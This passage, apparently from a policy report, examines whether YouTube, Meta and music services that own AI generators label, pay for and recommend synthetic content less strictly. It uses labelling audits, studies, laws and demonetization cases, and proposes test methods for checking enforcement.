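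Critics can object that Google profits from a generator that makes impersonation easier, then offers the people impersonated a tool for finding the imitations. Stout reported that YouTube also expanded its AI editing tools at the September 2026 event where it announced plans for speaking-voice detection. YouTube's list of enrolment steps includes no fee, so calling this "selling protection" isn't quite accurate. The company still benefits if the tool keeps performers on the site or yields data for better detectors.

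Some people would use other generators if Google closed its own. Suppose 100 fake videos of a singer appear each month, 30 of them made with Google's tools. If Google blocked those 30 requests, users might make 20 of the videos elsewhere and abandon the other 10. Google's generator would then be responsible for 10 additional fakes, not 30, while its detection tool could help with all 100.

Google could help replace these invented numbers with real ones. It has the decoder for its own watermarks, so it could count how many confirmed impersonations came from its tools. Estimating how many users would go elsewhere is harder, but counting users before and after a new restriction would give some idea.

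Training on uploads probably adds less to the risk of impersonation than critics might suppose. Someone who wants to impersonate the woodworker can usually give the generator a picture of her, even if it wasn't trained on her uploads. Uploads matter more because they make the generator better in general, including at impersonation.

The reply about outside generators works best as a defence of detection, since finding the upload may be the best YouTube can do about a clip made with a rival's generator. It doesn't justify Google's failure to prevent clips made with its own generator. Google could refuse the request for such a clip, and nobody would have to enrol, check a list and wait for a decision. The reply also doesn't answer the complaint about consent, since a rival's willingness to train without permission wouldn't give Google permission.

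### How training could affect enforcement

A company that trains on uploads needs people to keep uploading, so it has a reason to protect them from imitators. Uploaders who could take valuable work elsewhere can press it hardest. Diab presented singing-voice detection as a response to artists, songwriters and label executives, alongside a change to payments for AI music, and a Universal Music executive praised both. An individual woodworker has much less leverage, especially if she can't find a similar audience elsewhere. A company that depends on uploaders may therefore set strict rules where large rights holders want them and weaker ones in other areas.

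Training on uploads also gives the company a reason to avoid rules about consent to training. If YouTube banned clips from any generator whose developer had trained on people's videos without letting them refuse, Veo's clips would break the rule. A rule against imitating someone's face or voice doesn't create this problem, because it applies to what a clip contains and not to how the generator was trained.

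YouTube's likeness detection won't flag the stranger's dovetail clip if it shows a different woman, no matter how much the generator learned from the woodworker's hands and camera angles. The woodworker could file a copyright claim if the clip reproduced her footage, but not merely because it taught the same joint in a similar workshop.

This has an innocent explanation. A reviewer can compare two faces but usually can't find out what a rival's model was trained on, so a host with no generator of its own would probably also base its rules on output. A fairer comparison would use only what YouTube can verify. YouTube knows what Google trained on, and it could let uploaders refuse training in a way that binds Google, without investigating any other company.

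Google wants clean training data, which gives it a reason to improve detection but not to ask for consent. Better detection can help it find more human-made videos whose creators never agreed to training. If YouTube extended its third-party setting to Google's own models and left it off by default, Google would probably lose a large amount of training data. Accepting that loss would be good evidence that the company was willing to apply its principle of creator control to itself.

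## Testing whether the company labels synthetic content, its own included

Labels on a company's own output are the clearest part of its enforcement to test. Google can know which clips Veo made, even though YouTube can't know what a rival's model was trained on. If a company fails to label a clip from an obscure open model, it can fairly reply that nothing in the file identified the clip as synthetic. It can't use that excuse for clips from its own generator, because it could have marked each one or kept a fingerprint, a short code computed from the picture or sound that software can match against later uploads.

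Meta, Google and TikTok all said they would automatically label content made with their own AI tools, according to Axios' *How Big Tech labels AI* (2024). Anyone with an ordinary account can test this promise by making a clip with one of these tools, uploading it and looking for the label.

### Where a label can go missing

Suppose someone makes a video with Veo, saves it and uploads it to YouTube, and no label appears. There are four likely faults.

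Veo may not have marked the file, which a tester can check by opening it in a metadata reader before uploading it. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported in March 2026 that Meta didn't seem to attach Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai site, even though Meta sits on the C2PA steering committee.

The mark may have been lost before the video reached YouTube. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, found that saving an AI video on his laptop before uploading it to another platform stripped out the metadata, as did cropping. Lost metadata is a weaker excuse when one company owns both the generator and the site, because it can also look for its own watermark.

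YouTube may not have read the mark, since sites check only for particular kinds of data. If a second site labels the same file, the mark was present and readable.

Finally, YouTube may have read the mark but shown viewers no label, or put the label where few people look. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. Outsiders can't observe internal use, but they can check menus, descriptions, the phone app and the website for a label that most viewers would miss.

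### Indicator's two audits

In October 2025, Indicator published its first audit, by Mantzarlis and Nasha Dutta. Over three weeks, they put up 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, while TikTok labelled clips from its in-app tool but no other AI videos. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings and said labelling was a work in progress. Google didn't respond.

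Mantzarlis repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. IPTC, a standards body for news media, then published an explanation of many of the misses. The table combines the two accounts.

| Platform | Share labelled | OpenAI's tools | Google's tools | Meta's tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All | All | None |
| Pinterest | 67% | All | None | Labelled |
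| YouTube | About 50% | All | Not given | None |
| TikTok | About a third | Not given | Not given | None |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Probably none | Probably none | Some |

Much of this pattern comes from incompatible formats. OpenAI and Google use a C2PA manifest to record that a file is synthetic, while Meta AI uses a simpler IPTC metadata tag. LinkedIn reads the manifest but not the tag, and Instagram seems to do the reverse. Pinterest reads both, but its software can't interpret Google's more complex manifest. IPTC recommends that every generator add both kinds of data.

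The totals also allow a rough estimate of how often YouTube labelled Google's own output. LinkedIn missed only Meta's items and Pinterest missed only Google's, and both scored 67%, so Meta and Google each supplied about a third of the items and OpenAI supplied the rest. YouTube labelled all of OpenAI's items and none of Meta's, so to reach about 50% overall it must have labelled roughly half of Google's.

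The same reasoning suggests that about 35 of the 105 images on Instagram came from Meta's tools. If Instagram reads only Meta's kind of tag, all 15 labels were on Meta's images, so it labelled about 43% of those and none of the images from rivals' tools.

YouTube labelled content from a rival's generator more reliably than content from Google's, as a conflict of interest would predict. Instagram did the opposite, labelling content from Meta's generator more reliably than content from its rivals'. Neither company came close to labelling everything its own tools had made.

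### What changed between and after the audits

Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share of content in March than in October, and Google had begun to add C2PA data more consistently. TikTok's change is the easiest to interpret because it labelled no AI videos from outside tools in October, but about a third of the content from three outside companies by March. For the other platforms, some of the rise could come from a different mix of tools in the second audit.

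Both audits came before YouTube changed its system in May 2026. YouTube announced in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* that it would automatically label videos when it detects significant photorealistic AI use that the creator hasn't disclosed. Creators can remove a label they think is wrong, unless the video was made with YouTube's own tools, such as Veo, or has C2PA data marking it as fully synthetic. YouTube also moved labels for realistic content to just below long videos and onto the picture in Shorts. Testers can now hold YouTube to a stricter standard than its 2024 promise, because a clip made with Veo should carry a label that the creator can't remove.

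Instagram began testing an "AI creator" label for profiles around the same time, according to EMARKETER's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps*. The label is voluntary, so it does nothing about the images that Instagram failed to recognise in March. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has also criticised the company's labels.

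### How precise the 33% figure is

The October result was 169 of 516, or 32.8%. If the posts were independent, the standard error would be the square root of 0.328 × 0.672 ÷ 516, or about 2.1 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 29% to 37%.

That interval is too narrow, because the posts probably weren't independent. If Pinterest can't read Google's manifest, it will miss one Google image after another, and the tenth miss adds almost no information to the first. Suppose the posts came in groups of ten, each with the same tool, format and platform, and the correlation between posts in a group was 0.5. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 516 posts would count as about 94 independent posts, and the interval would widen to about 23% to 42%.

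Even the wider interval covers only chance variation, not differences between the auditors' posts and what ordinary users upload. Someone who shares a clip straight from a phone app may keep metadata that the auditors lost by saving files first, while someone who reposts a screen recording will lose more.

### What happens to content that users post

Two other studies examined existing posts. They describe what viewers encounter, but the researchers usually couldn't tell which generator had made a video or whether the file had ever carried a mark.

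*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, by the non-profit AI Forensics, examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags, such as #health and #pope, in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Two people independently judged whether each post contained AI imagery, seeing only the pictures and videos, without labels or captions. After practice on an initial sample, they disagreed in about 4% of cases, which they settled by discussion.

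On TikTok, 58% of the AI content found on June 16 had no label, compared with 41% of the AI content found ten days later. Of the TikTok videos made entirely of AI imagery, 53% had labels, but only 17% of those that mixed AI with real footage did. Instagram had labelled 3 of 13 AI posts, a sample too small for a reliable percentage. Its website showed no AI labels, and its app often showed them only after a click.

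Only one of the TikTok labels came from TikTok itself. But TikTok had stressed in a risk assessment that it labelled more than four million AI videos within a year. Both can be true, since four million could be a small fraction of the AI videos on the site. A company that reports how many labels it has applied should also estimate how much synthetic content it left unlabelled.

The second study is a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology. Kuipers (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, collected 12,315 TikTok videos and YouTube Shorts with AI-related hashtags. She drew a sample of 616, in which half the videos on each platform had labels, and checked whether the platform's own rules called for a label on each video. Two researchers coded the first 140 and agreed well enough for one of them to code the rest alone.

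| Result | YouTube Shorts | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Label present and required | 49 | 151 |
| Label present but not required | 105 | 3 |
| Label missing but required | 29 | 74 |
| No label and none required | 125 | 80 |

In the sample, 63% of the YouTube videos and 67% of the TikTok videos that needed a label had one. These figures are distorted because the sample was split evenly between labelled and unlabelled videos, whereas only 37% of the TikTok videos in the full collection had labels. Weighting the sample to match the full collection lowers TikTok's figure to about 54% and raises YouTube's slightly to 65%.

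YouTube had 105 unnecessary labels and TikTok had 3. Almost all of YouTube's were on obviously unrealistic videos, where YouTube didn't require disclosure and an extra label misleads hardly anyone. Unrealistic videos also made up 85% of TikTok's 74 missing labels, because Kuipers took TikTok's rules to require labels on them. AI Forensics quoted the rules as requiring labels on realistic content, and on that reading most of the 74 weren't violations. A tester should therefore use realistic clips, which both platforms' rules clearly cover.

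Kuipers also found that 0.4% of the YouTube Shorts displayed a label in the video player. The rest of the labels were in the expanded description. A study that checked only whether a label existed would have credited YouTube with thousands of labels that viewers were unlikely to see.

### How to run a labelling test

A good test can be small, provided it separates the four faults and compares the company's own output with other content. For a company such as Google, it could go as follows:

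1. Make realistic but harmless clips from the same set of prompts with Google's generator and with a rival's that also marks its output. Add clips from an open model that adds no marks, and some real footage. The real footage matters because a site that labelled everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
2. Post half of Google's clips directly from its app, if the app allows it, and save the other half before uploading them. Better results for the first half would suggest that marks are getting lost in handling.
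3. Check every file for provenance data before upload. Afterwards, download the posted copy and check again. A missing mark in the copy isn't conclusive, because a site may read the data first and strip it later.
4. Upload the same files from a phone and a computer, spread over several accounts. In March, Indicator found that the device used for uploading could affect whether content got a label.
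5. Leave the AI disclosure box blank, since the aim is to test the company's detection and not the uploader's honesty. This may break the site's rules, which is another reason to use harmless scenes and to delete the posts, or disclose the AI use, once the test is over.
6. Look for labels after an hour, a day and a week, in case the site's detection takes time.
7. Have someone who doesn't know which tool made each clip look for the labels from a separate account, on both a phone and a computer. She should record the wording, the position and the number of clicks needed to see each label, and keep dated screenshots.

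The number of clips needed depends on how small a difference the testers want to find. If YouTube's true labeling rate were 90% for a rival's clips and 70% for Google's, testers would need about 60 independent clips in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. The clips won't be independent, so adding more prompts, accounts and upload routes is better than posting many near-copies of one clip.

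Testers should publish results for each combination of generator and platform, with the raw records, because a platform's overall labeling rate depends heavily on which generators are tested. In March, LinkedIn would have scored 100% if Indicator had left out Meta's generator.

### Which labelling laws apply

By December 2026, the EU, China, India and California all had labelling laws in force. They differ in whether they bind the company that makes the generator, the site that hosts the content, or both.

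| Place | Duties on the generator's owner | Duties on the host |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Mark output so software can detect it | None under the AI Act for hosting alone |
| China | Add visible labels and metadata | Check uploads and label synthetic ones |
| India | Add visible labels and metadata | Large social media sites must ask uploaders, check their answers and label |
| California | Add a hidden mark, offer a visible label and provide a free detector | None until January 2027, when large platforms must show provenance data |

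Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Generators already on the market had until December 2 to meet the marking requirement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. National authorities handle most enforcement, but the Commission's AI Office is responsible for AI systems built into the largest platforms.

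The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who must mark or label synthetic content under Article 50. A site that only distributes other people's content has no labelling duty, although the Commission strongly encourages it to preserve marks and help viewers recognise synthetic content. A very large platform that builds a generator into its service can count as the generator's provider, and must then mark its output. The guidelines accept metadata alone only in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system, so a mark that disappears when someone saves the file will rarely be enough.

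The AI Act requires people who use AI professionally to label deepfakes, which it defines as synthetic content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and falsely appears authentic. The stranger in the workshop example wouldn't have to label the clip if he posted it purely for fun, but if he regularly earned money from such clips, he would have to label any that met the definition. In both cases, Google would have to mark the file, but the Act wouldn't require YouTube to read that mark and tell viewers.

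The Digital Services Act partly fills this gap. It requires very large platforms to reduce the risks their services create, and it lists prominent labels on deceptive synthetic media as one way to do so. This lets regulators act against a platform that persistently fails to label such media, but the Act doesn't require a label on every synthetic clip.

Google and Meta have both signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling, which about 190 organisations had joined by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. Signing gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Meta's announcement, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026), mentioned that the company had released a research demo of a tool for checking whether an image came from Meta AI. If the tool works reliably, it will be harder for Meta to say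 that Instagram can't recognise images from Meta AI.

China's rules took effect in September 2025. Some evidence suggests they also apply to dual-role companies. Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* reports that in April 2026 the Chinese internet regulator warned three ByteDance AI services over missing labels. Billo sells advertising videos, so this is weaker evidence than a notice from the regulator itself. India's rules date from February 2026.

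California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026 and applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. That month, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for only six of the thirteen companies it examined and had fooled all but one of those detectors. A detector does little to serve the law's purpose if simple edits to a file defeat it, so testers should try edited copies as well as originals.

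### Telling unwillingness from technical failure

A company may label only 30% of synthetic content because it doesn't want labels or because its software is faulty, and testers can't infer which from the rate alone. This is true even for the company's own output, because engineers may have built the generator and the site separately, years apart, and never connected them properly.

LinkedIn labelled all of Google's items in March, so Google's marks were readable and YouTube could have read them. But Pinterest, which has no reason to protect Google's generators, labelled none of them. Google's marks were evidently harder to read than OpenAI's, which makes an innocent explanation of YouTube's result more plausible. Google later decided to make labels permanent on its own tools' output, which also counts against deliberate leniency, provided the labels actually appear.

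Instagram's record suggests less effort than other platforms made, but no more bias toward its owner's generator. It was the only platform that didn't improve between the audits, and by the estimate above it missed more than half of Meta's own images. But a company trying to protect its generator would be unlikely to label some of its own images while leaving its rivals' unlabeled. This pattern is better explained by Meta treating labeling as a low priority than by an attempt at concealment.

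Comparing different parts of one company can show whether it uses its detection tools consistently. Billo reports that in June 2026 Meta began using C2PA data to detect AI content made with other companies' tools in advertisements. If Instagram still ignores the same data in ordinary posts, a lack of software isn't the reason. Meta might have a good reason to start with advertisements, such as their smaller number, but that would be a choice about priorities.

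Testers could also compare countries with different laws by uploading a Veo clip to YouTube and viewing it from India, where large platforms must label synthetic content, and from France, where the AI Act places no such duty on a host. If the label appeared only in India, YouTube couldn't blame its software for leaving it out in France.

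## Judging which synthetic content gets paid and recommended

Payment and recommendations influence how many synthetic clips people make more than labels do, because makers need viewers to earn anything. They are also harder to test, since outsiders cannot see what a channel earns or why it appeared in someone's feed.

### How makers earn money

Hosts mostly pay uploaders through advertising shares, creator bonuses and subscription pools. An advertising share is a percentage of what the host earns from advertisements around the uploader's video. YouTube gives members of its Partner Program 55% of this revenue on ordinary videos. A creator bonus comes from the host's own budget and rewards content that reaches a target, usually a number of views. A subscription pool is a share of subscribers' fees, which the host divides among tracks or videos according to how often people play them.

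Generators make it cheap to produce many clips, which can be profitable under any of these systems. Suppose a few clips do well, most get hardly any views, and the average clip earns $1. Nobody could live on filming one clip a day, but someone who generates 100 a day would earn $100 a day.

Tang and Wikström, of Queensland University of Technology, interviewed people who make AI videos for income. One of them, Xiaonan, started after an internet company laid him off. He runs six TikTok accounts, each with more than 100,000 followers, and said he earns money from the "productivity gap" between people who use AI and people who don't. Many people who take his course are students, housewives or unemployed. One technique is to take a popular video from Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, mute it, add AI narration in another language and post it on TikTok. Some makers run dozens of accounts, each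 aimed at a different country.

Xiaonan said in a live-streamed tutorial that he earned more than $5,500 from TikTok in one month. But he sells classes and access to a private chat group, so he has a reason to make the business sound lucrative. Withholding payment for videos also won't stop someone who uses them to sell courses.

Michigan Public described a creator named Garilao whose AI videos had almost 500 million views. He thanks people who comment that his work is slop, because their comments count as engagement.

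### What a ban would cost the host

The payment system affects how much a host loses by refusing synthetic content. Suppose a music service pays out a fixed pool of $100 million from subscriptions, and fully AI-generated tracks get 5% of the streams and so $5 million. If the service excludes those tracks, the $5 million goes to other makers, and the service loses nothing unless subscribers miss the tracks enough to leave. A record label with 30% of the remaining streams would gain $1.5 million, so labels have a good reason to ask for the exclusion.

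Suppose the service also sells $10 million of advertisements around AI tracks and keeps 45% of that revenue. If people stopped listening when the tracks disappeared, a ban would cost the service $4.5 million. If 80% of the listening moved to other tracks with just as many advertisements, the ban would cost $0.9 million.

The service could also leave the tracks up, keep selling ads around them and stop paying the makers. It would then keep the whole $10 million, $5.5 million more than before. YouTube's terms let it show ads on videos whose makers get no share. When a host announces that it has demonetized a channel, testers should therefore check whether the videos still carry ads, because if they do, the host has penalized the maker without giving up any of its own revenue.

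### What YouTube refuses to pay for

In July 2025, YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" policy "inauthentic content" and specified that it covered mass-produced videos. YouTube called this a minor update and said that such videos had never qualified for payment. In July 2026, it set out three categories that can cost a channel its revenue:

- Generic or repetitive content, such as slideshows with little commentary or AI clips made from a template.
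- Unsatisfying or off-putting content, such as endless scenes of animals in danger, or realistic images of a celebrity death that never happened.
- AI personas that pose as human experts on subjects such as health, law, money or politics.

YouTube's reviewers judge a channel as a whole. They can't watch every video, so they may focus on the channel's main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, and the videos that account for most of its watch time.

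A demonetized AI "doctor" can keep appearing in recommendations if its videos don't break YouTube's other rules. YouTube says it withholds payment from such channels to protect viewers who might be confused. This gives people less reason to create more AI doctors, but it doesn't help viewers who have already taken bad advice from one.

Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, said the company was trying to distinguish people who use AI to improve original work from those who mass-produce similar videos for advertising revenue. The Desk's *YouTube clamps down on low-quality, artificial intelligence-generated videos* (2026) connected the changes to YouTube's competition with television for advertisers, who care about what appears next to their brands. A company that cared only about profit might well adopt the same rules for that reason.

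It is unclear how much YouTube's monetization rules changed in July 2026. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026), YouTube only improved the wording. But an AI lawyer who gave different advice in every video wouldn't clearly have counted as "repetitive or mass-produced", YouTube's 2025 wording. If YouTube was already refusing to pay such channels, their owners could hardly have known. The uncertainty also makes YouTube's enforcement harder to test, because anyone comparing it before and after a generator launch needs to know when the rules changed.

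The published rules don't favour Google's generators. A template made with Veo counts against a channel as much as one made with a rival's tool. YouTube also lists acceptable uses of AI, such as visualising an original character or generating a background, without specifying whose tool to use.

### The channels that YouTube removed

Kapwing, a video-editing company, listed the 100 most-subscribed channels of "AI slop", its term for careless, low-quality generated content that people use to farm views or sway political opinion. Sixteen of these channels, with a total of 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, later disappeared or lost all their videos. IBTimes UK's *Is YouTube Finally Cracking Down on AI?* reported that the removals began in late 2025 and sped up in January 2026, when YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, named AI slop as a priority for the year.

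Net Influencer's *YouTube removes major AI slop channels* reports that 11 of the 16 channels disappeared and five stayed active but empty. Some less careful reports said that YouTube terminated all 16. Kapwing estimated that the 16 had earned about $9.8 million a year, using the midpoints of ranges from the analytics site Social Blade. If that was the makers' 55% share, YouTube's was about $8 million. The removals therefore cost YouTube roughly 0.02% of its 2024 advertising revenue of about $36 billion, even if none of the viewers watched anything else on the site instead.

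The removals therefore show that YouTube will act against very large AI channels when doing so costs it little, but not what it would do if much more money were at stake. The other 84 channels on Kapwing's list were not removed this time. The Decoder reported that the ten highest earners among AI slop channels made an estimated $33.6 million a year, more than three times as much as the 16 removed channels combined.

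YouTube may also act faster when a powerful company complains. In December 2025, it terminated two channels that used AI to make fake film trailers. OECD's *YouTube Shuts Down AI-Generated Fake Movie Trailer Channels* (2025) says the case involved Disney's intellectual property. Three months later, DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) described more than two dozen channels that no film studio had reason to complain about, with synthetic news hosts who sometimes reported invented events. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but testers could look for one by comparing how long YouTube takes to act on complaints about similar channels from large rights holders and from others.

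Google may be removing far more small channels than large ones. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google researchers say is in use at a "major Online Video Platform". The system looks for groups of accounts that seem to share an origin and reuse a template, then removes the whole group. Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* reports that it removed 130,000 channels in 50,000 groups over six months. Google hasn't confirmed that the platform is YouTube.

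### Human creators caught by the rules

Many human creators make videos, such as narrated explainers or recordings of rain, without appearing on camera. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reported complaints from these "faceless" creators that YouTube's recommendations had begun to favour videos with a visible host. The complaints are plausible but hard to verify. A visible face is a poor test of whether a video is synthetic, since generators can produce faces and human narrators may never show theirs.

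YouTube was also testing a survey that asked viewers to rate on a five-point scale how much a video resembled AI slop. Some creators worried about its accuracy and about whether Google would use the answers to train its video models. The ratings could help YouTube demote bad AI videos, but they could also help train a generator to make videos that viewers don't recognise as AI. Google could settle the worry about training by promising to use the ratings only for recommendations.

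YouTube has made at least one clear mistake. *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music* (Kotzer, 2026) links to a report that YouTube restored the revenue of a man with ALS, who speaks with an AI voice, and apologised to him.

Fewer than 1% of the Google system's removals were reportedly overturned, but its error rate could be higher because some wrongful removals may never be overturned. If a host wrongly removes 50 of 1,000 channels and only 10 of those 50 owners appeal and win, the overturn rate is 1% but the error rate is 5%. The system treats shared templates and synchronised upload schedules as signs of spam, but Fstoppers notes that both are also normal at efficient media companies.

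These errors don't show whether Google is protecting its generators, because a host with no generator would make similar mistakes if it used the same signals. If YouTube corrected the errors faster for people who used its own AI tools, that would be evidence of bias.

### How much synthetic content the feed recommends

Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account and recorded the first 500 Shorts that YouTube showed it. Of these, 104 (21%) were AI-generated. None of the first 16 were AI-generated, but the proportion rose steadily after that.

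TechSpot's *More than 20% of YouTube's feed is now "AI slop," report finds* overstated the scope of the result. The test covered only Shorts, and some AI-generated videos aren't slop. It also tracked only one account, and YouTube chooses Shorts partly based on how an account responded to earlier ones, so a second new account might have seen a very different share. This is why *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* examined search results instead of feeds.

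Even with a reliable figure for the feed, testers couldn't tell whether YouTube favours synthetic Shorts without knowing what share of uploads are synthetic. A feed that was 21% synthetic would be showing each synthetic Short about 0.4 times as often as each human-made one if 40% of uploads were synthetic, but about 2.4 times as often if only 10% were. YouTube could estimate the share of uploads with its own detectors and publish it.

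YouTube tries to reduce low-quality AI videos while encouraging people to make other AI videos with its own tools. In the letter in which he promised to tackle slop, Mohan also said that more than a million channels a day had used YouTube's AI creation tools in December 2025. Dream Track, one of YouTube's music experiments, lets people generate soundtracks for their clips. Social Media Today reported that YouTube presents such tools as complementing artists' work, not replacing it. Kotzer adds that Google has invested in companies that make AI-generated videos for YouTube.

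These policies are compatible if people mostly use the tools for original work. YouTube could test this by checking whether the channels it demonetizes or removes were more likely to have used Google's generators than channels of similar size overall.

### Meta's demotion test

Meta has published unusually direct evidence of how it treats AI content in recommendations. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that Meta ran on every post with more than 500 views, or millions of posts a day. Meta added up the results for each creator to identify those who posted excessive amounts of AI content. It exempted creators with high engagement and demoted the rest, but only in recommendations to new and "marginal" users.

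Meta compared users who got the new recommendations with users who didn't. After six weeks, views by marginal users were 0.21% higher and sessions by young adults were 0.22% higher. So demoting AI content increased engagement for at least some users. The revenue a host gives up by demoting such content (R in the earlier formula) can therefore be negative.

The exemption shows how a commercial measure can shape enforcement. Two creators could post equal amounts of AI content, and Meta would demote only the less popular one. This is reasonable for harmless clips, since popular creators may be giving people what they want and Meta's aim may have been to improve recommendations, not to punish anyone for using AI. But if Meta applied it to deceptive clips, the exemption would protect the creators who reached the most people. The exemption doesn't depend on which generator the creators used, so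 it is evidence that engagement influenced the decision but not that Meta was protecting its own AI tools.

Meta's detector could recognise many synthetic posts on Instagram without reading their metadata, even though the platform labelled such posts poorly. On Meta's internal test, the detector found 83.5% of the AI posts on Instagram, and 88% of the posts it flagged really were AI. Meta still had a good reason not to publicly label every flagged post, since about 12% of the labels would have been wrong. The detector may also do worse on posts meant to deceive. Yang and colleagues built the test set partly by looking for posts whose text or comments mentioned AI, and a successful fake may have no such comments.

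### How music services compare

Music services face the same flood of content, and several changed their rules in late 2026. The table shows their positions in early December.

| Service | Generator | Labels | Recommendations | Payment for AI tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Google owns Lyria | Songs in which AI played a significant role | Shows low-quality AI music less often | None from subscriptions if fully AI; advertising revenue possible |
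| Spotify | Developing AI music products with record labels | AI artists | Restricts AI artists | None for any track below 1,000 streams |
| Deezer | None known | Fully AI tracks | Excludes fully AI tracks | None for fraudulent streams |
| Tidal | None known | Replaced by a ban | Replaced by a ban | Bans fully AI tracks from December 9 |

Tidal has the strictest rule. It previously accepted AI tracks but labelled them and paid no royalties on them. On November 24, it announced that it would remove every fully AI-generated track and stop distributors from delivering more, though it still allows musicians to use AI as an aid. Giella (2026) reported in *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* that 43% of the tracks Tidal had received in the previous 90 days were wholly AI-generated. Tidal said it wanted artists to be paid more and not to be "buried under tracks no one asked for". It had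 also taken down more than 65,000 tracks suspected of using other artists' names.

The ban makes mistakes more harmful. Bonifacic (2026), in *Tidal is banning AI-generated music entirely*, reported that Tidal expected to remove 29 million tracks. Even if 99% of them are AI-generated, the service will delete 290,000 that aren't. Deezer would keep a misidentified track available, but would mislabel it and leave it out of recommendations.

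YouTube's Waleed Diab said the company was excluding fully AI tracks from subscription payouts because subscribers' money "should benefit the people who make the music". He told Flynn that YouTube preferred not to remove whole categories of content, because it wanted to leave room for new things to grow. He also said that musicians who used Lyria or another company's AI tools for help could still earn revenue and be recommended. Tidal, which has no known generator, also allows AI-assisted music, so this part of YouTube's policy isn't evidence of favouritism.

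Spotify presented its October 2026 changes as a way to prioritise human artistry. Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop* says that Spotify labels AI acts with an "AI Persona" tag and bars them from editorial and algorithmic recommendations, while Flynn says only that it restricts them. Spotify has also said that its 1,000-stream threshold helps keep AI tracks from earning royalties. The threshold works against someone who spreads 1 million streams evenly over 2,000 tracks, but not over 100. It also applies to human musicians with small audiences. Deezer's payment rule targets fraud, such as using bots to play a track, whether or not AI made the music.

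### Do owners of generators enforce more softly?

The comparison is consistent with this claim, but it is weak evidence because it covers only four services. Tidal and Deezer have no known generator, and they have the clearest rules against fully AI tracks. Google owns a generator and Spotify is developing AI music products, and neither bans AI tracks or excludes all of them from recommendations. But even if owning or building a generator had no effect on policy, Google and Spotify would be the two most lenient services one time in six by chance.

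Which company is stricter also depends on the measure. On subscription payments, YouTube, which has an AI generator, is stricter than Deezer, which doesn't. YouTube excludes all fully AI tracks from these payouts, while Deezer withholds payment only for fraudulent streams. The earlier study of 40 platforms also found that some sites with their own AI tools limited payment for synthetic work.

Another explanation, from Creative Bloq, is that subscription services want to protect a shared pool, while YouTube wants more videos to sell advertisements against. This fits the theoretical result that advertising platforms moderate less strictly than subscription ones. It also fits YouTube's decision to exclude AI tracks from its subscription pool, which costs it nothing, but not to ban them from the site, which would cost it advertising revenue. Google owns Lyria in both cases, so owning the generator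 can't by itself explain the difference.

However, the business model doesn't explain why YouTube lets fully AI tracks earn advertising revenue. As the invented example showed, a host can keep running advertisements on tracks without paying their makers. One possible reason is that keeping the makers' advertising share would be hard to defend in public because only YouTube would gain, whereas removing AI tracks from the subscription pool would benefit music companies. Another is that Lyria would be less attractive if people couldn't earn anything from the tracks they made with it. The available evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

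YouTube still pays for fully AI-generated videos if they are original enough, but it won't share subscription revenue with fully AI-generated songs, however original. Record labels are probably part of the reason. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, points out that YouTube needs good relations with the music industry to remain an important place to promote music. Ordinary video makers have less leverage.

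Hosts that don't have their own generators have also tolerated synthetic content. Deezer keeps AI tracks available, and Tidal did until this year. Tidal's ownership didn't change when it announced its ban on them, but AI tracks had reached more than 60% of deliveries on one day in November. More uploads can make a host stricter even when its financial interest in generators stays the same.

A better test would compare how often YouTube recommends similar clips made with Google's and rivals' generators, but view counts vary so much that small differences would be hard to detect. If two-thirds of otherwise similar clips fell within a twentyfold range of views, testers would need about 1,000 clips from each generator to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference. Posting that many would also make the testers look like the spammers YouTube is trying to remove. Google could make the comparison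 much more easily from its own records. It could match channels on subject, size and upload rate, then check whether those that use Veo lose revenue or recommendations less often than those that use rival generators.

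## Comparing stated policy with internal limits: Meta and deepfake scam advertisements

Companies rarely publish comparisons like that, but their internal records sometimes become public through leaks, lawsuits or regulators. These records are the strongest evidence of bias because they can show staff weighing revenue when deciding how to apply a rule.

Four things are worth looking for:

- How certain the company must be of a violation before it acts.
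- How much revenue its enforcers may cost it.
- How many people and how much computing power they have.
- Who can overrule them, and what reasons that person gave.

A company can leave its published rules untouched and still weaken them by changing any of these.

### Reuters and the Meta documents

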